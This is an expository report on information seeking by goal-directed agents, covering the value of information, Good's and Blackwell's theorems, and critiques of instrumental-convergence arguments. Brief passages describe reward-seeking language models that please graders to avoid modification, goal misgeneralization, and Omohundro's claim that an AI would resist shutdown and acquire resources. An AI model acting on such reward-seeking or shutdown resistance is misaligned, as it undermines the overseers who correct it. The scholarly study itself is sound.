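# Information seeking by goal-directed agents and what it reveals about their goals

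## Goals, means and acting in order to learn

An agent seeks information when it chooses an action because of what it expects the action to reveal. People do this when they knock on a wall to find the stud, and animals and many machines do it too. Almost any agent with a goal has to seek some information, so it is hard to infer which goal an agent has from its information seeking.

Someone switches on a robot in an office building it has never been in. It rolls down a corridor, opens doors, reads their labels, looks into a stairwell and comes back. It might be there to clean, steal a laptop, find a particular person or draw a floor plan. An onlooker who sees only the first few minutes will have trouble telling which, because a cleaner, a thief, a messenger and a surveyor all need to know where things are before they can do much else. Their behaviour differs later, for example when the cleaner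 fetches a mop or the thief leaves by the fire exit.

This case raises three questions. Does almost every goal give an agent a reason to learn about its surroundings? When is learning itself the goal rather than a means to something else? And what can an observer infer about an agent's goals from watching it explore?

### Ends and means

A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with another goal. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which uses "final" instead of "terminal", gives the example of tax returns. Most people file one every year, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. They file to keep trouble away from the things they do care about. Similarly, the cleaning robot uses the supply closet only to get the floors clean, and would have no use for it if they were already clean.

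Convergent instrumental behavior is behavior that helps with most goals, so we should expect agents with quite different goals to share it. Whether information seeking is convergent in this sense, and under what conditions, needs a separate argument. Knowledge can also be a final goal rather than a means, as it is for the knowledge-seeking agents that theorists have designed.

The surveyor robot's terminal goal may well be to give someone an accurate floor plan, although it seems to be the only one of the four robots for which learning is the goal. In that case, knowing the building is a means to drawing the plan, much as knowing where the closet is was a means to mopping. A robot that wanted only to know the building would not need to draw anything.

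In this report, saying that a robot "wants" something, or that a machine has a goal, means predicting that it will choose actions that achieve the goal and will choose different ones when circumstances change. This implies nothing about whether the machine has feelings. Bostrom warns against the habit of attributing human drives to machines, as when people complain that the car did not want to start.

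### Actions that inform and actions that get things done

*Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) uses a distinction that David Kirsh and Paul Maglio drew in cognitive science in 1994. Epistemic actions uncover information or make it easier to use, while pragmatic actions advance the task directly. For example, someone solving a Rubik's Cube changes the puzzle by turning one face, but can also turn the whole cube to see a hidden side without changing the puzzle.

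An observer can tell those two turns apart because one of them changes only the view. Most cases are harder to distinguish. People press on a door to find out whether it is locked, or dip a toe into a pool to gauge the temperature (Croom, Zhou and Firestone, 2023, *Seeing and understanding epistemic actions*). But Croom, Zhou and Firestone (2024) point out in a follow-up, *Learning or doing?*, that the same push may be an attempt to open the door. Liu and colleagues write that "Purpose is not visible in an action's surface form." They conclude that a list of a software agent's actions is not enough for an audit, and that the record should also contain the decision the agent was facing and what it expected to learn.

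An agent can seek information in three ways, which Liu and colleagues call acquiring, transforming and probing. It can acquire evidence it lacks, as the robot does when it reads a label. It can transform evidence it already has, for instance by turning a list of the corridors it has driven along into a sketch that shows the dead ends. Or it can probe by provoking a response, for instance by flipping a circuit breaker to find out which rooms go dark. Flipping the breaker changes the building, so an onlooker could easily mistake it for sabotage.

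### Beliefs, signals and what information is worth

Suppose the robot is there to clean and the supply closet is in either the east wing or the west wing. If it heads for the wrong wing, it loses six minutes. This is a complete decision problem, with a set of possible states of the world (closet east, closet west), a set of actions (go east, go west) and a payoff for each action in each state (nothing lost, or six minutes lost). The economist Whitmeyer (2024), in *Can One Hear the Shape of a Decision Problem?*, defines a decision problem the same way, with a utility function giving the payoffs.

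The robot's prior belief is the probability it gives to each state before it looks. Suppose it has no idea which wing the closet is in, so it gives each of the two wings a probability of one half. A signal is an observation whose probability depends on the true state. For example, an arrow on the wall is a signal if it points to the correct wing four times out of five. The robot learns nothing about the closet from a cracked floor tile that is equally likely to be there wherever the closet is.

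When the robot sees the arrow pointing east, it updates its belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each state by the probability of seeing that arrow in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. This gives its posterior belief, which here is an 80 percent chance that the closet is in the east wing.

The value of information is how much an agent's best expected payoff rises if it sees a signal before acting. Without the arrow, the robot expects to lose three minutes whichever way it goes. If it follows the arrow, it takes the wrong wing one time in five and expects to lose 1.2 minutes, so the arrow is worth 1.8 minutes. Looking may also take time or other resources. Under the standard rule, given by Liu and colleagues, an agent should work out the expected value of its later decision after each possible inquiry, subtract the resources the inquiry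 uses, and act at once if no inquiry leaves it better off than acting now. If reading the arrow takes a two-minute detour, the robot does better to guess.

Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty from seeing a signal, whether or not the signal is useful, and is measured in bits. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, the sum of −p log₂ p over all possible states, where p is the probability of each state. A fifty-fifty belief has an entropy of one bit and an 80–20 belief has about 0.72 bits, so the arrow yields an information gain of about 0.28 bits. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that experimenters choose experiments by their expected information gain, as the survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) recounts.

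The word "expected" is needed in that definition because a particular observation can raise uncertainty, even though a signal can never raise it on average. If the robot had started out 90 percent sure of the east wing and then seen the arrow pointing west, its confidence in the east wing would have dropped to about 69 percent, leaving it less certain than before.

The arrow carries the same 0.28 bits for a messenger robot that starts with the same fifty-fifty belief about the closet. But if the person the robot is looking for is waiting in the lobby, the closet's location makes no difference to what the robot should do, and the value of the information is zero. For this reason, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, distinguish entropy from the value of learning the true state. Entropy depends only on how spread out an agent's belief is, while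 the value also depends on what the agent prefers.

### What the agent wants, what it believes and how able it is

If the robot rolls straight past the supply closet, an observer can't tell why from that alone. The robot may not be there to clean. It may be there to clean but mistake the closet for an electrical cupboard, or it may know what is inside but have a gripper that can't work the handle.

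An agent's behavior depends on its goals, beliefs and competence, and the behavior alone does not show how much each contributed. Okcu and colleagues use much the same division for language model agents, which are programs that let a text-generating model act in an environment. They separate the agent's belief about its current situation, its preferences over outcomes, and the mechanism that uses both to choose an action. They note that faults in different parts can produce similar behavior but need different repairs. Exploration is ambiguous in the same way. A robot that opens the same door three times may have a use for the room, may expect its contents to have changed, or may not remember opening the door before.

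People who watch learning machines seem to use these categories without prompting. *Can you see how I learn?* (2025) gathered 264 statements from observers of software agents that were learning to navigate a tiled world with ice. Some statements were about the agent's goals, and others were about its knowledge or how it made decisions. One observer thought the agent "wants to explore and understand the environment". Another thought it was trying to avoid the ice, and a third thought it was just trying out different moves. Only the first described learning as something the agent wants, and even that description doesn't specify whether the agent wants to learn as an end or as a means.

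Competence is perhaps the easiest of the three to mistake for a goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, a robot that searches a building floor by floor shows that it is good at searching, but very little about what it is searching for.

People usually interpret each other's behavior by assuming they already know part of the explanation, such as what the other person wants. Someone who reaches the office door, pats every pocket and turns back for home has probably forgotten a keycard. This is easy to infer because everyone knows that people arriving at an office want to get in. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that observers often can't make such assumptions about language models, because the models' goals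 and beliefs are both uncertain and many combinations of the two fit what they do.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues that nobody can infer what a person values from behavior without assuming something about how that person plans. Even if we assume the person plans perfectly, behavior may not be enough to identify their values, because *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the same behavior can be optimal for two different sets of payoffs.

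An observer can still make progress by applying Bayes' rule to the agent, as the agent applies it to the building. The observer's hypotheses are combinations of a goal and a view of the situation. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models human observers as listing these combinations, giving each a starting weight, and, after every action, multiplying each weight by the probability of that action under that combination.

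The likelihood ratio determines how much the observer's opinion changes. It is how much more probable an observed behavior is under one hypothesis about the goal than under another. Suppose the observer starts at odds of 99 to 1 that the robot is a cleaner and not a thief. If cleaners and thieves are equally likely to open doors and read labels, the ratio is one and the odds stay at 99 to 1, however many doors the robot opens. If the robot then starts trying locked drawers, and a thief is ten times as likely as a cleaner to do that, the odds fall to 99 to 10, which puts the chance of a thief at about one in eleven.

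### Reward in training and the goal that results

Many artificial agents get their behavior from reinforcement learning. The agent acts and occasionally receives a number, the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions which led to more reward become more likely in similar situations. After many rounds, the result is a policy, a rule that determines what the agent does based on what it observes. If a cleaning robot earns reward only for removing dirt, and it has to open doors to find the dirt, the algorithm will strengthen door-opening as well as mopping. The designer chooses the reward and the algorithm uses it to adjust the policy, but the finished policy can run without reward and need not represent it at all. The essay *Physics of RL* distinguishes training that selects for reasoning about reward from training that selects for behavior that earns reward without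 any thought of it.

So a trained agent may pursue something other than the reward its designer used in training. Training responds to behavior, so it cannot distinguish between two goals that lead to the same behavior in every situation it covers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right instead.

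Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal other than the one its designers trained it on. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that still avoids every obstacle but navigates to the wrong place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also requires the agent to be capable of reaching the intended goal in the new situation, which excludes plain incompetence.

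Reward can also be either an end or a means. A language model might seek the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, as an end in itself. It might also seek approval to protect some other objective, for example by giving nobody a reason to modify the model. Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking because in both cases, while the grader is present, the model does what it believes the grader rewards.

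An agent can also keep pursuing a means after it has stopped being useful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that had learned to collect keys, which open boxes. In a new setting it kept collecting keys efficiently, although most of them were no longer useful for opening boxes. The agent may have come to treat keys as a goal in themselves, or it may have mistakenly believed that more boxes were coming. Its behaviour would look much the same in either case. Similarly, a robot that trained only in unfamiliar buildings, where reading the labels always helped, might keep reading them in a building it already knows.

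## When information helps an agent, whatever its goal

A robot that reads door labels in a building it already knows gains nothing, but it also loses nothing if reading takes no time or energy. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that if an agent maximizes its expected payoff and can see a signal for free before it acts, seeing the signal never lowers its best expected payoff. The proof holds whatever the payoffs are for, so it covers the cleaner, the thief, the messenger and the surveyor. It relies on several other assumptions, though, and free information can hurt an agent when one of them is false.

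### Two doors

A prize worth 1 is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open only one of them. The agent believes the prize is behind the left door with probability 0.6. Without looking, it opens the left door, for an expected value of 0.6. If it can first look behind both doors, it always finds the prize and the expected value rises to 1.0, so looking is worth 0.4.

Suppose instead that the agent has a sensor that points to the correct door 80 percent of the time, wherever the prize is. The probability that the prize is on the left and the sensor points left is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The probability that the prize is on the right and the sensor points left is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. The corresponding probabilities with the sensor pointing right are 0.12 for a prize on the left and 0.32 for a prize on the right. The agent does best to open whichever door the sensor points to, and it then wins with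 probability 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. Without the sensor, its best chance is 0.6, so the sensor is worth 0.2.

In 12 percent of cases the sensor points right although the prize is on the left, and the agent misses a prize it would have won by not looking. But in 32 percent of cases it wins a prize it would have missed, so looking raises its chance of winning by 0.2 overall. *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* argues that in some situations the gains do not make up for this risk of misleading evidence. When the signal is free, such a situation must violate one of the other premises of Good's theorem.

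A worse sensor might be right only 60 percent of the time. When it points left, the joint probabilities are 0.36 for the left door and 0.16 for the right, so the agent still opens the left door. When it points right, both are 0.24, so the agent has no reason to switch. It can open the left door every time and expect 0.6, the same as without the sensor.

| What the agent sees first | Information gain (bits) | Best expected payoff | Value of information |
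|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60 percent sensor | 0.028 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 80 percent sensor | 0.268 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both doors | 0.971 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The 60 percent sensor does change the agent's beliefs, by about 0.028 bits on average. An agent that paid for a single reading would either be making a mistake or want something besides the prize.

### Good's proof

Let pᵢ be the prior probability of state i, let u(a, i) be the payoff of action a in that state, and let q(k|i) be the probability of reading k when the state is i. For each action and reading, define

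g(a, k) = Σᵢ pᵢ q(k|i) u(a, i).

g(a, k) is the amount that taking action a when the reading is k adds to the agent's expected payoff. In the two-door case with the 80 percent sensor, g(open left, points left) is 0.48 and g(open right, points left) is 0.08.

An agent that doesn't look has to choose one action for all readings, so its best expected payoff is maxₐ Σₖ g(a, k). An agent that looks can choose a different action for each reading, so its best expected payoff is Σₖ maxₐ g(a, k).

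Now take any action b. For each reading k, the best action does at least as well as b does, so maxₐ g(a, k) ≥ g(b, k). Adding this up over all the readings gives

Σₖ maxₐ g(a, k) ≥ Σₖ g(b, k).

This is true for every b, including the action that is best without looking, so the average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages, which completes the proof. For the 80 percent sensor, the average of the maxima is 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.80. Without looking, opening the left door gives 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60 and opening the right door gives 0.08 + 0.32 = 0.40, so the maximum of the averages is 0.60.

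Informally, an agent that has looked can still do anything it could have done before, because it can ignore what it saw. The argument holds whatever u rewards, whether that is clean floors, stolen laptops or paperclips.

Good was answering a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised about a racehorse named Eclipse, which Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. A bettor can calculate the probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that and everything else the bettor knows. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so the puzzle is why the bettor should use the second. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence expects to do at least as well. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that Frank Ramsey had already sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and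 L. J. Savage proved a form of it in 1954, also before Good.

Torsell also cites the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who published two related arguments in 1931. One assumes that a bettor's probabilities match how often the events really happen, and concludes that the bettor's actual gains will be at least as large with more evidence. The other drops that assumption and concludes only that the bettor's *expected* gains, calculated from the bettor's own probabilities, will be at least as large.

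Good's theorem guarantees only that an agent expects to do at least as well by using information as by ignoring it. Suppose the two-door agent believes its sensor is right 80 percent of the time, but it is really right half the time. The agent will follow the sensor and win half the time, when it could have won 60 percent of the time by ignoring it. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the agent expected to win 80 percent of the time. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* describes a less contrived case. For small samples and certain prediction tasks, a Bayesian who starts from a noninformative prior, which is meant to favor no hypothesis, makes worse predictions by updating on some information than by ignoring it.

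### When one signal beats another for every goal

Good compared seeing a signal with seeing nothing. The statistician David Blackwell asked when one signal is better than another for every agent, whatever its prior and payoffs.

Suppose someone reverses each reading of the 80 percent sensor with probability 1/3. The result points to the correct door with probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6, so it behaves exactly like the 60 percent sensor. A signal that can be produced from another by adding noise that doesn't depend on the true state is called a garbling of that other signal.

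Blackwell proved in the early 1950s that every agent weakly prefers one signal to a second exactly when the second is a garbling of the first. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a third equivalent condition, which is that an agent with the better signal can carry out every strategy it could with the worse one.

One direction is easy to prove. An agent with the 80 percent sensor can roll a die and reverse the reading if the die shows one or two. This lets it copy any plan available to an agent with the 60 percent sensor, so it can do at least as well. Good's theorem is the extreme case, since an agent can garble any signal until it carries no information.

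*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses geometry to show the other direction. Each plan can be described by how likely it makes each action in each state. The plans that an agent can carry out with signal A form a convex set, because the agent can mix any two plans by tossing a coin. If signal B is not a garbling of A, then B allows some plan outside that set, and a flat surface separates this plan from the set. The coefficients of that surface serve as payoffs, one for each action in each state. An agent with those payoffs does strictly better with B than with A.

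Many pairs of signals have no such ranking. One example is the 80 percent sensor and a detector that lights up the correct door half the time and stays dark otherwise. The two are equally useful to the original agent. With the detector, it wins for certain half the time and has its usual 0.6 chance the other half, so its overall chance of winning is 0.8.

Suppose the agent can also walk away from both doors for a sure payoff of 0.9. The 80 percent sensor never makes it more than 86 percent confident in either door, so it walks away whatever the sensor shows, and the sensor doesn't raise its expected payoff. The detector raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. The sensor is more useful than the detector to an agent that can't walk away and values the prize at 1.5 behind the right door and 1 behind the left. That agent's expected payoff is 0.6 without looking, 0.90 with the detector and 0.96 with the sensor.

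*Lower Bounds for Prior Independent Algorithms* (2021) points out that if two sets of payoffs rank a pair of signals in opposite ways, neither signal can be a garbling of the other. Two agents can have the same prior and both need to know where a prize is, but which signal each should prefer depends on its payoffs.

### When information is worth nothing

Good's theorem allows a signal to have zero value, as the 60 percent sensor does. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) shows when this happens.

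The argument starts from the agent's best expected payoff as a function of its belief. If p is the probability of the left door, the two-door agent expects p from opening the left door and 1 − p from opening the right, so its best payoff is the larger of the two. The graph of this function is a V with its corner at p = 0.5. A signal splits the agent's belief into several possible posteriors, which average to the prior. The 80 percent sensor splits 0.6 into 0.86 and 0.27, on opposite sides of the corner, and the average payoff at those two points is higher than the payoff at 0.6. The 60 percent sensor splits it into 0.69 and 0.50, which are on the same straight arm, so the average payoff equals the payoff at 0.6.

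De Lara and Gossner define the confidence set of a prior as the set of beliefs at which every action that is optimal now would still be optimal. For the two-door agent, this is every p from 0.5 to 1. They prove that information has zero value exactly when the posterior is certain to fall in the confidence set, or equivalently, when some action that is optimal now stays optimal after every reading.

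The gain from information is strictly positive unless some single action is optimal after every outcome. Torsell writes that it is strictly positive unless the set of optimal actions is the same after every outcome, which is slightly too broad, because the sets can differ and still share an action. When the 60 percent sensor points left, only the left door is optimal, and when it points right, both doors are. The agent can choose the left door either way, so the sensor's value is zero.

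A confidence set can be wide if the agent has a safe option. In one of De Lara and Gossner's examples, an agent facing two possible states can choose a payoff of 3 in the first and 0 in the second, 2 in both, or 0 in the first and 2.5 in the second. With a fifty-fifty prior, it takes the safe 2. It would make the same choice at any probability of the second state between one third and four fifths, so a signal can change its belief a lot and still be worthless.

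At the other extreme, an undecided agent can benefit from very weak evidence. If the two-door agent starts at 50–50 instead of 60–40, the 60 percent sensor raises its expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.6. The information gain is almost the same, 0.029 bits instead of 0.028, but the sensor's value rises from zero to 0.1.

De Lara and Gossner show the same pattern with insurance. A customer may learn that the risk of a loss is higher or lower than it seemed by a small amount ε. The news is worth nothing to someone who thinks the risk is too low to insure against, since even bad news wouldn't lead them to buy a policy. For someone exactly undecided about buying, it is worth an amount proportional to ε. Someone who already has a policy can adjust the coverage a little, which is worth much less, an amount proportional to ε².

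The discussion so far covers one signal before one decision, but signals that are worthless alone can be valuable together. Suppose the two-door agent starts again at 60–40 in favor of the left door and takes two independent readings from the 60 percent sensor. The probability that both readings point right and the left door is correct is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096. The probability that both point right and the right door is correct is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144. Two readings pointing right therefore give the agent a reason to switch, and the pair is worth the difference, 0.048. Someone who saw the agent take the first reading but not the second could wrongly conclude that it was wasting its time.

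Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026) address this problem in robot learning in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*. They imagine a robot replacing a control board in an unfamiliar appliance. It has to look at how the cables are connected before it unplugs them, because it can't see the arrangement afterwards, but it uses what it saw only hundreds of steps later. They propose rewarding the robot for an observation according to how much the observation raises the return the robot could achieve. When two observations help only in combination, both should get credit. The quantity the learning algorithm uses is the value of information as defined here. They have not yet tested the algorithm itself.

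### When free information hurts

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, summarize the assumptions of Good's theorem. The information must be free, and the agent's actions must not affect the probabilities of the states. The agent must also be dynamically consistent, meaning that it will later choose as it now plans to, and its prior must satisfy certain technical conditions. Other agents' responses to what it learns are a further complication. Each of these assumptions can fail, so predicting real agents' behavior from the theorem requires care.

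In practice, the condition that usually fails first is that observing is free. For example, the cleaning robot did better to guess when reading an arrow was worth 1.8 minutes but took a two-minute detour. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall, 2018) applies this to animals, with expected reproduction as the payoff. If a free observation would be worth exactly zero, one that lowers the payoff by c is worth −c, so an animal that can do nothing about a cue, or won't encounter one, does better not to look out for it. Field and Bonsall suggest that this could help explain why sleeping animals respond so little to their surroundings. They also propose, as a hypothesis to test, that it might explain why animals seem to stop updating like Bayesians in complex environments.

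The agent must also be free to ignore what it sees. If a sensor is right 55 percent of the time, an agent that can ignore it still wins 60 percent of the time, but one that has to open whichever door the sensor points to wins only 55 percent. A rule that obliges an official to act on every alarm can have this effect.

An agent's own habits can dictate its choice in the same way. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser, who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the worst option. He also imagines a prisoner about to receive a brain parasite that will make him believe the opposite of whatever the experiment shows. Both should refuse free information if they know this will happen.

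Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds when the agent can't put what it learned into words, as long as it trusts its future beliefs. Roughly, this means that if it supposes it will later give a claim a probability of 0.7, it must give the claim 0.7 under that supposition. The prisoner fails this test, and an ordinary agent that doubts its own reasoning might fail it too. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that agents have good reasons to be uncertain whether they will update correctly, and that this uncertainty can make it rational to reject free and relevant evidence.

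How likely an agent must be to misuse a signal before it does better not to look depends on the signal. If the two-door agent thinks it might read the 80 percent sensor backwards and open the wrong door, the sensor is still worth using unless the chance of this is above one in three. The 55 percent sensor offers no gain even when used correctly, so any chance that the agent will follow it blindly makes it better not to look.

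An agent can also change something by checking it. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until they need it. He lights it to check that it is dry, which uses it up.

Information can also fail to help agents that treat their own choices as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. An experimenter has already used a psychological test to predict the agent's choice. The opaque box contains $1,000,000 if the experimenter predicted that the agent would take only that box, and is otherwise empty. If the predictions are right 90 percent of the time, an evidential decision theorist, who judges each act by what to expect given that one performs it, expects $900,000 from taking only the opaque box and $101,000 from taking both.

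Now the experimenter offers a free peek into the opaque box and says the predictions are just as accurate for people who peek. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, it will take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. It foresees this and expects $101,000 from peeking, so it declines. An agent that counts only what its choice would cause takes both boxes either way, so the peek neither helps nor hurts it. Good's proof assumes that the probabilities of the states don't depend on which act the agent chooses, and the evidential agent's reasoning violates that assumption.

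### More than one prior

Good's agent maximizes expected utility with a single prior, but some agents have several priors that seem equally defensible and no way to choose between them. Such an agent can use a cautious rule called Γ-maximin, which picks the plan whose lowest expected payoff across the priors is highest. Iskandar (2026) proves in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* that free information still never has negative value under this rule if the available plans include those that ignore the signal. Without those plans, the value can be negative.

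Iskandar's counterexample amounts to a bet on two fair coins. The agent sees the first coin but not the second. The coins always match under one prior and always differ under the other. The agent can stay out and get nothing, or bet that the coins match, which pays 1 if they do and −1 if they don't. Without looking, it stays out, because the bet's worst-case expected payoff is −1. If it instead has to bet when the first coin shows one face and stay out when it shows the other, it bets half the time. Under the unfavorable prior it loses every bet, for an expected payoff of −1/2, so looking makes it worse off by 1/2. The loss disappears if the agent may stay out whatever the first coin shows.

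Having that option is not enough if the agent won't take it later. Suppose the same agent is offered a different bet, which costs 0.4 and pays 1 if the second coin lands heads. Before the agent looks at the first coin, both priors give heads a probability of one half, so the bet has an expected value of 0.1 under both. If the agent then sees that the first coin is heads, one prior makes the second coin certain to be heads and the other makes it certain to be tails. The worst case is now a loss of 0.4, so the agent turns the bet down. It would do the same if the first coin were tails. An agent that could foresee this should be willing to pay up to 0.1 not to look.

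The probability was exactly one half and now ranges from zero to one, an effect called dilation. *When Ignorance Is Bliss* shows how an agent can avoid dilation by ignoring the information. Departures from expected utility can have similar effects even when the agent has only one prior. Iskandar credits the economist Peter Wakker with showing that an agent can be averse to information if its preferences violate the independence axiom, under which an outcome shared by two gambles should not affect the choice between them.

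Information can also fail to help an agent with a single prior if that prior is odd enough. London and Mohseni credit *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 2008) with showing this for several kinds of prior. One kind is improper, meaning that its weights add up to infinity instead of one. Another is not countably additive, so it can give every whole number a probability of zero and still give the whole numbers together a probability of one.

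Imagine that someone picks two whole numbers, X and Y, and that an agent considers all whole numbers equally likely for each. By symmetry, it gives X > Y a probability of one half. But whatever Y is, only finitely many whole numbers are smaller and infinitely many are larger, so on seeing Y the agent becomes certain that X is larger. Suppose it can take a bet that wins 1 if X > Y and loses 2 otherwise. Before seeing Y, it expects to lose 0.5 and would refuse, yet it knows that it would accept after a free look at Y. It should therefore avoid looking. This could hardly happen to a robot in an office building, where the possibilities are finite.

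### When someone else is watching

Other people's reactions cause trouble much more often. London and Mohseni cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that when someone acquires information, the way others respond can leave people worse off.

Two neighboring farmers each have a harvest worth 1. A flood will destroy exactly one of the two harvests, with equal probability. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what they end up with, so both dislike risk. If they agree to split the surviving harvest, each is sure of half a harvest and a utility of about 0.71. Without the agreement, each has an expected utility of 0.5.

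One farmer now gets a free and perfect flood forecast before making the deal. If the neighbor doesn't know about it, the farmer can agree to share when the forecast is bad and refuse when it is good, for an expected utility of about 0.85. If the neighbor sees the farmer reading it, the neighbor knows that the farmer would offer to share only when about to lose everything, and so refuses. The farmer's expected utility is then back to 0.5, about 0.21 lower than it would have been without the forecast.

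Ignoring the forecast after reading it would not help the farmer, because the neighbor reacts to the farmer having read it, regardless of what the farmer does next. London and Mohseni connect such failures in games to the premise that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states, which Newcomb's problem also violates. Here the state is whether the neighbor will agree to share, and the farmer changed its probability by being seen with the forecast.

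## From useful information to the prediction that agents will seek it

Good's theorem is about one agent facing one decision. To predict what agents in general will do, including agents whose goals nobody knows, we need a longer argument:

1. Most goals leave an agent uncertain about something that matters to its choices.
2. Learning about it would raise the agent's expected payoff.
3. Learning about it usually costs less than it is worth.
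4. A capable agent notices this and acts on it.
5. Therefore, most capable agents seek information.

The four premises can each hold in most cases without all four holding together in most cases. If each one holds in 80 percent of the cases where the earlier ones hold, all four hold in only 41 percent of cases.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom wrote about knowledge

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) names Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom as the most prominent advocates of instrumental convergence and lists information among the proposed convergent goals. But Omohundro and Bostrom wrote less about information than this might suggest.

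Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire space, time, free energy and matter. The talk mostly discusses the machine's knowledge of itself. A system that can rewrite its own software will first want to understand itself in detail, and to make its goals explicit so that future versions keep them. It will also want to learn faster within its domain, because that improves its performance from then on. The abstract of *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007) lists much the same drives, and none of them is a drive to learn about the outside world. Omohundro therefore gives the chess robot a reason to study its own code, but no separate argument that it would explore its surroundings.

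Bostrom states his general claim about information in one sentence, at the end of a paragraph about cognitive enhancement: "agents will tend to instrumentally value many kinds of information." He then mostly discusses exceptions. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Knowledge takes time to acquire and space to store, some agents may want to be ignorant of certain facts, and others may do better in negotiations if they don't know too much. Bostrom's example of an agent that stops needing to think is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and digests part of its own brain. He also lists scientific curiosity among the final values that we can't assume a superintelligence would share.

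### Goals that give little reason to look

The first premise fails for many ordinary goals. A robot has little to learn if its goal is to stay on its charger, or if it has already cleaned the same room a thousand times. An agent with a short-lived goal also has little time to use what it learns. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes a superintelligent agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible, so stopping to improve its own mind would delay the delivery.

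It is less clear that agents with easy goals will seek information. Bostrom describes an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can still check that there really are 32, and it can keep checking forever if it has nothing better to do.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 1 percent chance that it has miscounted. Each check catches 90 percent of any remaining errors, raises no false alarms, and lets the agent fix what it finds. The first check raises its chance of success by 0.009, the second by about 0.0009 and the third by about 0.00009. These gains never reach zero, so the agent keeps checking if checks have no downside. If each check has a downside that the agent weighs the same as a 0.0001 drop in its chance of success, it stops after two. An easy goal therefore limits information seeking only when looking has a downside.

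The second premise needs more support than Good's theorem, which shows only that free information does no harm under the theorem's assumptions. Information has positive value only if it could change what the agent does. It can have negative value for an agent that treats its choices as evidence, as in Newcomb's problem. In Gallow's version of that problem, such an agent would give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, unless it could commit in advance to a choice and stick to it whatever it learned.

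The premise about what it takes to get information is the weakest, because no theorem supports it. Gallow separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis conflates: that something would be valuable to have, and that it is rational to pursue it. Being a billionaire would help most people achieve their goals, but few try to become one, because the attempt would take years and probably fail. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* also argues for separating the two claims.

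One reply is that looking has almost no downside for a very capable agent. Gallow objects that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes it is small is assuming something about the agent's desires. That seems right in general, but the downside is often lost time and energy, which matter to most goals at least a little. A faster robot can read the arrow on the wall with a ten-second detour instead of a two-minute one. But a more capable robot may also gain less from reading the arrow, because it can better guess where the supply closet is. So it isn't obvious that greater capability leads to more looking.

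Bostrom supports the premise about noticing by arguing that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognize their instrumental reasons. But the agent must also estimate a signal's value before seeing it. A robot that has never come across a wall sign has no reason to detour for one, however intelligent it is.

### How many goals does free information help?

Tarsney gives "most goals" a precise meaning. In each situation an agent could enter, it has certain lotteries available, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. The agent maximizes expected utility, but we know nothing about its utilities, which are drawn from some distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no assignment of utilities, and has zero probability of making the agent indifferent to everything. Tarsney calls such an agent a random agent.

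Suppose a random agent has to choose between two situations, one of which offers more of something, such as power or information. That thing is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the situation with more of it as the one with less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the situation with more, and absolutely convergent if the agent does so with probability 1.

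Free information is at least weakly convergent, because an agent can ignore what it learns and so keeps every lottery it already had. It is strictly convergent when it adds a new lottery. It is absolutely convergent when it extends the set of lotteries in every direction, because then every agent that cares about anything can do better.

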